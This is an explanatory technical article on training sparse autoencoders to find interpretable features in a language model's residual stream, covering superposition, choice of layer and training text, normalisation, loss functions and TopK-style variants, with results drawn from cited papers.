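# Sparse autoencoders for finding features in a language model's residual stream

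## The residual stream and the problem of reading it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts that a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model's developers can look up every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabeled, and a single one often means nothing by itself. Researchers hope that each unit of a sparse autoencoder will stand for one concept, such as an apostrophe or a reference to a court case. They still disagree about the extent to which the units do this, and about whether the language model itself uses these concepts or the autoencoder introduces them.

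### One running sum per token

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token that could come next. The vectors have the same length, d, in every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts d in the hundreds for small models and up to tens of thousands for large ones.

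Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token to another, so that the vector for "she" can pick up something about an "Alice" earlier in the sentence. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add to the vector instead of replacing it, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

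r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is a token's vector after layer i, a(i) is what the attention block adds, and m(i) is what the MLP block adds. The residual stream is this running sum, which starts from r(0), the token's starting vector. A model's activations are the numbers it holds at this or any other internal point while it processes a text.

After layer 20, the stream at a given token is the sum of the starting vector and forty block outputs. The stream does no computing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. A block in layer 3 can add something that a block in layer 15 uses, and the addition stays in the sum unless some block in between cancels it. The stream is an attractive place to study a model because everything later layers receive from earlier ones must pass through it.

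The residual stream is also crowded. An MLP block typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 hidden units for each dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret, and they preferred to trace the connections between pairs of layers.

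### Coordinates, outputs and neurons

An MLP block multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, then applies a nonlinear function to each number in that vector separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The block then multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, which brings it back to length d so that it can be added to the stream. Many current models use a more elaborate step between the two matrices, but it still acts on each number separately.

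This leaves three sets of numbers that are easy to confuse:

| | What it is | How many | Does a nonlinearity act on each number separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinate | One number in the running sum r(i) | d | No |
| MLP output coordinate | One number in m(i), after the down-projection | d | No |
| MLP neuron | One hidden unit, after the nonlinearity | Typically 4d | Yes |

Papers sometimes use the term "neuron basis" for the coordinates of a model's activations in general. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) spells out a stricter usage, which reserves "neuron" for the hidden units of an MLP. The distinction matters in practice. When Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that control its choice between singular and plural verbs, they needed about 100 times fewer units when counting MLP neurons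 than when counting MLP output coordinates.

The last column of the table gives the reason. A basis is the set of axes used to write down a vector. A surveyor can describe the same spot by its distances north and east of a tower, or by different numbers along axes turned by 30 degrees. We can change the axes of the residual stream in the same way, by applying any rotation R of the d-dimensional space to everything that enters the stream and building the reverse rotation R⁻¹ into every matrix W that takes its input from the stream. A block then receives W R⁻¹ R r, which equals W r, so the model makes the same predictions even though the coordinates of its residual stream are different. If coordinate 317 happened to track French text in the original model, it would track some arbitrary mixture in the rotated copy. Nothing in the architecture favours either version, so there is no reason to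 expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The same is true of MLP outputs, since the down-projection has already mixed the neurons together and no nonlinearity follows.

The trick fails with neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before the ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The computation therefore depends on the choice of axes, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis. This is a reason to expect concepts to line up with individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

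Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked the rotation argument on a model with 200 million parameters. They replaced its normalization step with one that treats all directions alike, then rotated every matrix at random. The model's prediction error hardly changed.

They also studied why a few coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others, which should not happen if all axes are equal. In their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had such outliers. But when they trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the blocks, the outliers vanished from the stream and performance stayed the same. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, because it rescales the update to each weight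 separately. If so, the outliers are a by-product of training and are not necessary for the model's performance.

Researchers have had little success interpreting individual coordinates. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, inspected individual coordinates in BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found them "not semantically meaningful". Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, examined the coordinate that best tracked apostrophes in a small model's stream and found that it carried different information at different activation levels.

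### More concepts than dimensions

If single coordinates mean nothing, we can look instead for meaning in directions, which are fixed mixtures of coordinates. This search assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits into two claims. The first is that an activation vector breaks down into features, which are properties of the input that one can understand independently of each other. The second is that each feature corresponds to a direction. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, they contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activation vector. Only the step from features to vector has to be linear, so the features themselves may be complicated functions of the text.

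The classic evidence that features are directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Yun and colleagues cite earlier work that decomposed the vector for "apple" into 0.22 of a direction for mobile phones and IT, 0.16 of "fruit", 0.11 of "organism", 0.09 of "dessert" and a remainder. The architecture is another reason to expect directions, because every block begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which can pick out a direction in one step. Other arrangements are possible but would take several layers to decode.

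What counts as a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third definition, but conceded that it was slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to check whether a tool has found a model's features.

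Because neurons have a privileged basis, researchers can sometimes find features by examining individual neurons. The image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that clearly detect curves. But it also has one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

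The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a network has to store five features in two dimensions. It could give two of them perpendicular directions and drop the other three, or it could point all five at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. In the pentagon, when one feature is active with strength 1, the measurement is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 along each of the remaining two. A ReLU removes the negative values and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right feature.

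Superposition can make the vector ambiguous when two features are active at once. Two features that are not neighbours add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly at the corner between them. A weak activation of the feature at that corner would produce the same vector. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so collisions like this are rare.

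Elhage and colleagues saw this happen when they trained tiny networks on artificial data with five features. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Real models have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension d, even though only d directions can be exactly perpendicular.

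Superposition in full-sized language models remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a small calculation. They considered a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features, although a single neuron that mixes two features is not superposition.

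Four years after the toy models, researchers still disagree about superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take it as their starting point, while Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes polysemantic neurons to more ordinary causes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. The residual stream is hard to read on any of these views, because its coordinates would be arbitrary even if every neuron were perfectly readable. Reading it requires some way of finding the directions that matter.

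### Where the method came from

Sparse coding, which represents each input with a few active elements from a large set, is older than transformers and comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, modelled cells in the visual cortex as a sparse code for natural images and examined the case where the code has more elements than the input has dimensions. In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the same idea to the residual stream of a 12-layer BERT, learning one set of directions for all the layers together. The activation of one direction was enough to identify "left" in the sense of "departed" about as accurately as a version of BERT trained for the task. Their method required solving a small optimization problem for every vector they decomposed. In 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a simpler method, a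 one-layer autoencoder with a penalty on activity, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It recovered the known features from artificial data that had twice as many features as dimensions. Their results on a real language model's neurons looked different from those on the artificial data and were inconclusive. Two papers in 2023 then established the method. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whereas Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 directions and did not study the residual stream.

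Finding exactly which few of several thousand directions produced a given vector is intractable, but powerful approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues tried some of these but deliberately chose the simpler autoencoder. It can be trained on very large datasets, which they thought necessary for a model with broad training. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP block, so the model could plausibly extract whatever the autoencoder can from the activations. This is a reason to prefer the weaker method, but it does not show that the model uses the features the autoencoder finds.

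A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector, such as the residual stream after one layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called its dictionary. A transcoder is similarly sparse, but it predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP block, from that component's input.

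## Choosing the layer, the place and the text

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and collect its activation vectors. They must choose which text to use and where in the model to collect the vectors. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) lists three usual places in each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block and the residual stream. The autoencoder's units, which researchers call latents, can represent only what is present at the chosen place when the model reads the chosen kind of text.

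### Why the residual stream

An autoencoder trained on the output of one MLP block can find only features in what that block writes. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks, so a single autoencoder trained on it can find features from across those blocks.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave two more reasons in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP block has neurons, so the autoencoder takes less compute to train and run. They also worried about what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several blocks may each compute part of a feature because training puts little pressure on the model to compute it in one particular layer. An autoencoder trained on one of those blocks would receive only that block's part, whereas the stream adds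 the parts together. If blocks after the chosen point supply the rest of a feature, though, the autoencoder still gets an incomplete version.

The drawback is that a sum doesn't show what each block contributed. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The autoencoder for layer 5 has a latent for panic, but layers 0 to 4 each have a latent that is active on almost exactly the same tokens. The information was in the stream from the start, and the later layers passed it on. Someone who looked only at layer 5 might wrongly conclude that the model works out at that layer that a text is about panic. To learn which block computed something, researchers have to study the blocks themselves, for example with transcoders.

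### Why a middle layer

Templeton and colleagues chose the model's middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features. Features in early layers tend to be simpler, such as those for words that start with certain letters. Some latents also become more specialised in later layers. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found a layer-2 latent for "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, and a related layer-4 latent that responds mainly to evidence in court.

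Toward the last layer, the residual stream increasingly represents the next token instead of the text so far. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) left the last layer out of some comparisons in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* because they regard its activations as only the model's prediction.

"Middle" covers a wide range of layers. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, describe using a layer about three quarters of the way through the model as standard practice. *Less is Enough* (2026) compared layers 8, 16 and 24 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reconstruction was worst at layer 8. Layer 16 came out ahead of layer 24 partly because it was better at detecting toxic text, by 3.46%, which is weak evidence for a general rule. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits middle layers with the richest features, but it also lists them as the most studied,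 so they may seem richest partly because researchers have looked there most.

A researcher with a specific question can use it to choose the layer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) chose layer 9 of a small Gemma model by activation patching, swapping activations between runs of the model to see which ones change its answers. The researchers ran this test on some of the multiple-choice questions they wanted the model to fail.

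Zeng and colleagues chose a layer for each token instead of using a fixed one. At each layer between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model, they estimated how much the model's confidence in the correct next token would fall if they set the stream to zero there. They then trained the autoencoder on the vector from the layer with the largest estimated drop. When they put the reconstructions back into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, its prediction error fell by 0.20, whereas it rose by 0.10 with an ordinary autoencoder at a fixed layer. They attribute the improvement to removing components irrelevant to the prediction. However, their method needs the correct next token to pick the layer, even during testing, and a model generating text doesn't have that token yet. The improvement may come partly from this extra information.

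### How much repeats from layer to layer

The evidence suggests that a model's layers share some features but not all. Researchers may therefore need more than one autoencoder, but not one for every layer.

Balcells and colleagues compared 24,576 latents per layer over 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed on if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. More than half of the latents had no such match, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. They found no sign of the missing features in the part of the activations that the next layer's autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which suggests that the features had split, merged or disappeared, and that the autoencoder had not just missed them. The threshold is strict, though, and *Analyze Feature Flow* cites other work from 2024 in which most features in the stream stayed relatively unchanged.

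Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on all layers, treating the vector from each layer as a separate training example. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones.

To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers, and divided that by the spread of all latents' activity taken together. A ratio of 0 would mean that every latent was active at only one layer, and a ratio of 1 that latents had no preference for particular layers. Over many tokens, the ratio was between 0.54 and 0.88, and it was generally higher for larger models. But on any one token, a latent's activity was spread only 1 to 10% as widely as its activity over all tokens. A latent might be active at layer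 4 for one word and at layer 9 for another, but it rarely stayed active from layer 4 to layer 9 for the same word.

They also trained ordinary autoencoders on single layers of Pythia-70M and tested each one on the other layers. For some of these autoencoders, the table shows the percentage of the variation in the activations that they failed to reproduce.

| Trained on | Tested on layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
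|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 6.7 | 38.0 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Layer 2 | 65.3 | 42.7 | 10.2 | 43.9 | 60.9 |
| Layer 4 | 86.5 | 77.8 | 57.0 | 40.4 | 13.6 |
| All layers | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

A dictionary trained on one layer fits even the next layer poorly. A dictionary trained on all the layers does almost as well on each layer as one trained on that layer alone, but training it takes about as much computation as training a separate autoencoder for each.

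Much of the information does carry over, even if the directions change. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found that they could predict a large part of a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's with a matrix A and a constant vector c. They then trained the later autoencoder only on what was left over:

r(later) = h(later) − (A h(earlier) + c)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the layer in question. The reconstruction of the later vector is the autoencoder's output plus the prediction from the reconstructed earlier vector. This is meant to keep the later dictionary from using latents on information that the earlier one already covers.

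The researchers tested this on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and on several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B. The resulting dictionaries contained fewer near-duplicate directions than those of ordinary autoencoders. They reproduced less of the variation in Pythia's activations (78 to 86%, against 82 to 90%) but preserved the model's predictions better in most settings. When all the selected layers of Gemma were replaced with reconstructions at once, prediction error rose by 1.6 to 2.4 with ordinary autoencoders and by 0.7 to 1.1 with the new ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new autoencoders also use the latents of earlier layers to reconstruct each later layer.

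In Pythia, ordinary autoencoders still did better at replacing several layers in a single run when few latents could be active at once. They were also usually better at removing a misleading association without damaging useful information. Poduval and colleagues leave open which layers to choose.

One middle layer is a reasonable place to start when studying what a model represents about a text, though a concept missing there may be present in another layer. Following a computation requires several layers, and covering all of them produces a lot of repetition. Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total, and noted that many of these latents probably overlap. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the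 model had.

Using one network to read and reconstruct many layers jointly also takes a lot of computation. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) reports that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless engineers exploit the fact that most latents are inactive. A few evenly spaced layers are a sensible compromise.

### General, chat or specialised text

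Most autoencoders learn from web pages, books and code, similar to the language model's own training text, but the people who use them often care more about how a chatbot behaves in conversation. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs without chat-format text or images, yet some of their latents responded to both. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an autoencoder that OpenAI trained on the base version of GPT-4o, before its training as an assistant, using 136 billion tokens of ordinary documents. The researchers then applied it to conversations with later versions of the model.

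The unlearning researchers tested how well an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B transfers to the chat version. When they put its reconstructions into each model, the prediction error rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the autoencoder fits both about equally well. But they tested it on web text, so the dictionary may still lack features that matter mainly in conversations.

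One remedy is to train on conversations. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. Another remedy is to train separate autoencoders for the chat model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3, according to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training on even narrower text. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and when it is trained on broad text, it uses them for the most common patterns. Autoencoders trained only on medical text had more specific and more interpretable medical latents than Google DeepMind's general-purpose ones. However, a medical dictionary can't be expected to reveal unforeseen behaviour in other areas, and finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons for surveying a model.

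The amount of text matters too, and how much is needed depends on the purpose. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction quality often levelled off early, but the latents took longer to settle. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed a strict one-to-one matching test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even though many of its latents would change with more text. Random samples of text generally gave better reconstructions, but samples chosen for diversity often gave latents that were easier to describe.

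### Normalisation and outliers

Residual-stream vectors get longer from layer to layer as blocks add to them. Researchers therefore usually rescale the vectors before training, so that the same training settings work in different places in the model. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all vectors by a single number, chosen to make the average squared length equal to the number of dimensions, which preserved the relative differences in length between tokens. Zeng and colleagues mixed vectors from several layers, so without rescaling, the layers with the longest vectors would have dominated the training. They rescaled each vector separately and stored its original scale so that they could restore it afterwards.

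A few tokens cause a similar problem within a single layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations at these tokens, often several orders of magnitude larger than normal. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that they appear in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. Researchers link them to attention sinks, uninformative early tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention.

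Autoencoders learn by reducing the squared error of their reconstructions, so tokens with very large activations can dominate training. If a stream has 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 1, an ordinary vector has a squared length of about 4,096. A single coordinate of 1,000 adds a million, so missing it adds as much error as failing completely on about 240 ordinary tokens. Such a coordinate also inflates the average that researchers use for rescaling. Lawson and colleagues excluded the special tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text or fill empty space. This removes many of the worst cases, but not those at delimiters within the text.

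### Averages over a turn or a passage

An autoencoder that works token by token produces too many activations to read through. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token answer yields 100,000 activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls many of these latents "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn (one user or assistant message) and trained an otherwise ordinary autoencoder on the averages. Averaging mostly removes the details of individual words, which vary from token to token, but keeps the topic and tone. In one example, they ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a chatbot's answer from LMSYS-Chat-1M that gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (it is 88). The most active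 latents of a token-level autoencoder concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged one had a latent for wrong answers to digit puzzles.

Der and colleagues then had a Claude model judge lists of latent descriptions for 2,000 turns. With token-level latents, it matched the list to the right turn out of ten 95% of the time, compared with 74% for turn-averaged latents. But when asked which list described a turn's general characteristics more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list 80% of the time. Claude had also written the summaries used as the standard for completeness. A text-similarity measure that needed no judge also favoured turn averages, but only slightly (0.663 against 0.647 for the better of two token-level methods).

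The averages also make it easier to trace how latents influence each other. For a 250-token conversation with ten turns, a diagram covering four layers would have about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000.

Averaging over a turn loses detail. On individual tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder's error was 1.8 times the average squared length of the vectors, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been more accurate. Brief events are probably captured worst, since a feature present at only one token in 500 contributes a five-hundredth of its strength to the average. Der and colleagues also trained a combined autoencoder, with some latents for the average and others for the details. It reconstructed both almost as well as the specialised versions, but the judge usually found its descriptions less complete.

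*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied averaging to ordinary documents, in chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs a chunk's own average. In a random sample of its latents, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level autoencoder trained on the same text. Mean-Chunk also depended less on particular words. When the researchers rewrote passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, removing cues such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of them, while the two token-level autoencoders in the comparison each detected fewer than 5%.

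Another version, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk that the model has processed separately. This encourages latents to capture what the two chunks have in common, such as their subject. Given one chunk, Cross-Chunk ranked another from the same document among its top five candidates 77% of the time, even though the two shared few words. The best token-level method did so 64% of the time.

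Despite these gains, the latents may describe a text well without corresponding to anything the model computes with. No block ever receives the average of a turn or chunk as its input, and Cross-Chunk isn't even trained to reconstruct the activations it is given. Wang and colleagues do have some evidence that Mean-Chunk's directions matter to the model. Adding them to the residual stream during generation steered the text towards the concepts in the latents' descriptions more effectively than adding token-level directions did.

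## Training the autoencoder

After collecting activation vectors, researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct each one from a few dictionary directions. The simplest way to keep the number of directions small also makes the reconstructions less accurate.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation vector x, which has d numbers, into a vector z with one number for each latent:

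z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent. Multiplying it by x measures how far x extends along each row's direction, and b_enc shifts each measurement up or down. Researchers call the results pre-activations, and the function f sets most of them to zero. In the early autoencoders for language models, f was ReLU, which sets only the negative ones to zero.

The decoder turns z back into a vector with d numbers:

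x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a vector b_dec that is the same for every token.

Training lowers a single number, the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is low when the reconstruction is accurate. This term alone would not make the latents sparse, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in countless ways, many of which use a large share of the latents. The rest of the formula, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant λ. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but training lowers the loss through tiny changes to the weights, and these changes alter the sum of the activations while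 almost never altering the number of active latents.

The squared error gives more weight to directions in which the activations have a larger scale. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, note that if a network stretches one direction 100 times more than another, an error in the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as an error in the second that was the same size before the stretching. On artificial data whose features existed before the stretching, undoing it raised the match between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91. When the features belonged to the stretched space, undoing it made the match worse. The best scaling therefore depends on how the model arranges its features, which researchers don't know in advance.

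### One training step

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the recipe that Google used for its Gemma 3 models. A training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Shuffle the collected activation vectors and take a batch of 4,096.
2. Encode each vector to get its latent activations.
3. Decode the activations to get the reconstructions.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the autoencoder's weights. The Adam algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
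5. Rescale every decoder direction to length 1.

The rescaling stops training from lowering the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 1. If training halves the activation and doubles the direction's length, the latent adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but its penalty falls from 2λ to λ. Repeating this could bring the penalty close to zero without switching off any latents. Cunningham and colleagues normalised their dictionary for this reason. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another solution, which multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Halving one and doubling the other then leaves the penalty unchanged.

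The rescaling cancels any change an update makes to a direction's length. McDougall and colleagues therefore remove the part of the gradient that would lengthen or shorten the direction, and give Adam only the part that would rotate it.

McDougall and colleagues initialized the decoder with random directions and copied them into the encoder, then let the two matrices diverge during training. Cunningham and colleagues kept the matrices identical because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Sharing a matrix also halves the memory needed. With separate matrices, an encoder row can tilt away from directions that interfere with it, while the decoder direction stays where it gives the best reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 50,000 steps, which gives latents time to become useful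 before the penalty reaches full strength.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives a recipe for training an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3-8B. The encoder and decoder matrices together contain about 537 million weights. Training takes 244,140 steps of 2,048 vectors each, or about 500 million tokens in total.

### An example with three directions

A small example shows what the encoder gets right and wrong. Suppose activations are two-dimensional and the model uses them to store three features, whose directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The autoencoder has already learned these as its decoder directions. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, there are no biases, and the activation function f is ReLU. Each latent is therefore the dot product of the input with that latent's decoder direction, or zero if the dot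 product is negative.

The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each direction has a component of −0.5 along each of the others. For the input 2v₁, the pre-activations are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the latents (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2v₁, the original input.

When the input is v₁ + v₂, the first latent gets 1 from v₁ and −0.5 from v₂, for a total of 0.5. The second latent also gets 0.5, and the third gets −1, which ReLU sets to 0. The latents are then (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0), so the reconstruction is half of v₁ + v₂. Since v₁ + v₂ has length 1, the missing half has length 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25.

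The encoder is therefore accurate when one feature is active and inaccurate when two are. If each of the three features is present on a random 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens with any feature have more than one. If each is present on a random half of tokens, 57% of the tokens with any feature have more than one. The method, like superposition, depends on features being sparse.

Inputs with two features would also distort the dictionary if training continued. Gradient descent on the squared error moves each active latent's direction towards the missing part of the vector, which here points halfway between v₁ and v₂, so each update would turn the two directions towards each other.

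If all three features are active with strength 1, their directions cancel out and the input is zero. The autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly with no active latents, even though it has missed every feature. A low squared error therefore doesn't prove that the latents match the features.

So far the example has ignored the penalty. Let λ be 0.1 and consider the input 2v₁ again. If the first latent has activation z and the others are off, the loss is

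(2 − z)² + 0.1z

For an activation z whose correct value is 2, the loss (2 − z)² + 0.1z has slope −2(2 − z) + 0.1, which is zero at z = 1.95. The loss there is 0.1975, compared with 0.2 at z = 2. Training therefore makes the activation slightly too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

For a single feature, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from any strength. With λ = 0.1, a strength of 2 loses only 2.5%, but a strength of 0.2 falls to 0.15, and anything below 0.05 becomes zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that multiplying the activations by a correction factor after training doesn't fully solve this shrinkage problem, because the penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn worse directions.

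ReLU makes the trade-off harder. Interference from other features can leave a latent's pre-activation slightly above zero when its own feature is absent. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.3 would remove false activations of up to 0.3, but it would also reduce a correct activation of 2 to 1.7.

### Choosing which latents are active

Newer types of autoencoder avoid shrinkage by separating the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength. They make the choice in different ways:

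| Type | Which latents are active | What keeps the number small |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive pre-activation | A penalty on the sum of activations |
| TopK | The k highest on each token | The choice of k |
| BatchTopK | The n × k highest across a batch of n tokens | The choice of k, as an average |
| JumpReLU | All above their own learned thresholds | A penalty on the number of active latents |
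| Gated | All whose separate on-off gate is open | An L1 penalty on the gate alone |

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed TopK for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK needs no sparsity penalty in its loss, so training avoids the shrinkage of activations that such a penalty causes. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ.

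"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measured shrinkage by taking trained autoencoders, keeping the same latents active and solving for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's own activations for ReLU autoencoders, as expected from shrinkage, but not for TopK autoencoders. Using the corrected activations closed only part of the gap in reconstruction accuracy between ReLU and TopK, so TopK must also choose better latents or learn better directions.

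The autoencoder can be trained with gradients even though keeping only the top k latents is a hard cut-off. Gradients pass through the chosen latents as if the choice were fixed, and the other latents get no gradient from that token's reconstruction. A latent that never makes the top k would therefore never improve, so Gao and colleagues added a small extra loss that helps prevent these dead latents.

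TopK's weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token. In the three-direction example, k = 1 suits the input 2v₁. But for v₁ + v₂ it keeps only one of the two activations of 0.5, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.75. TopK autoencoders also adapt closely to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues used well over k latents at test time, the reconstructions became substantially worse. Adding a second loss, computed with 4k active latents, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

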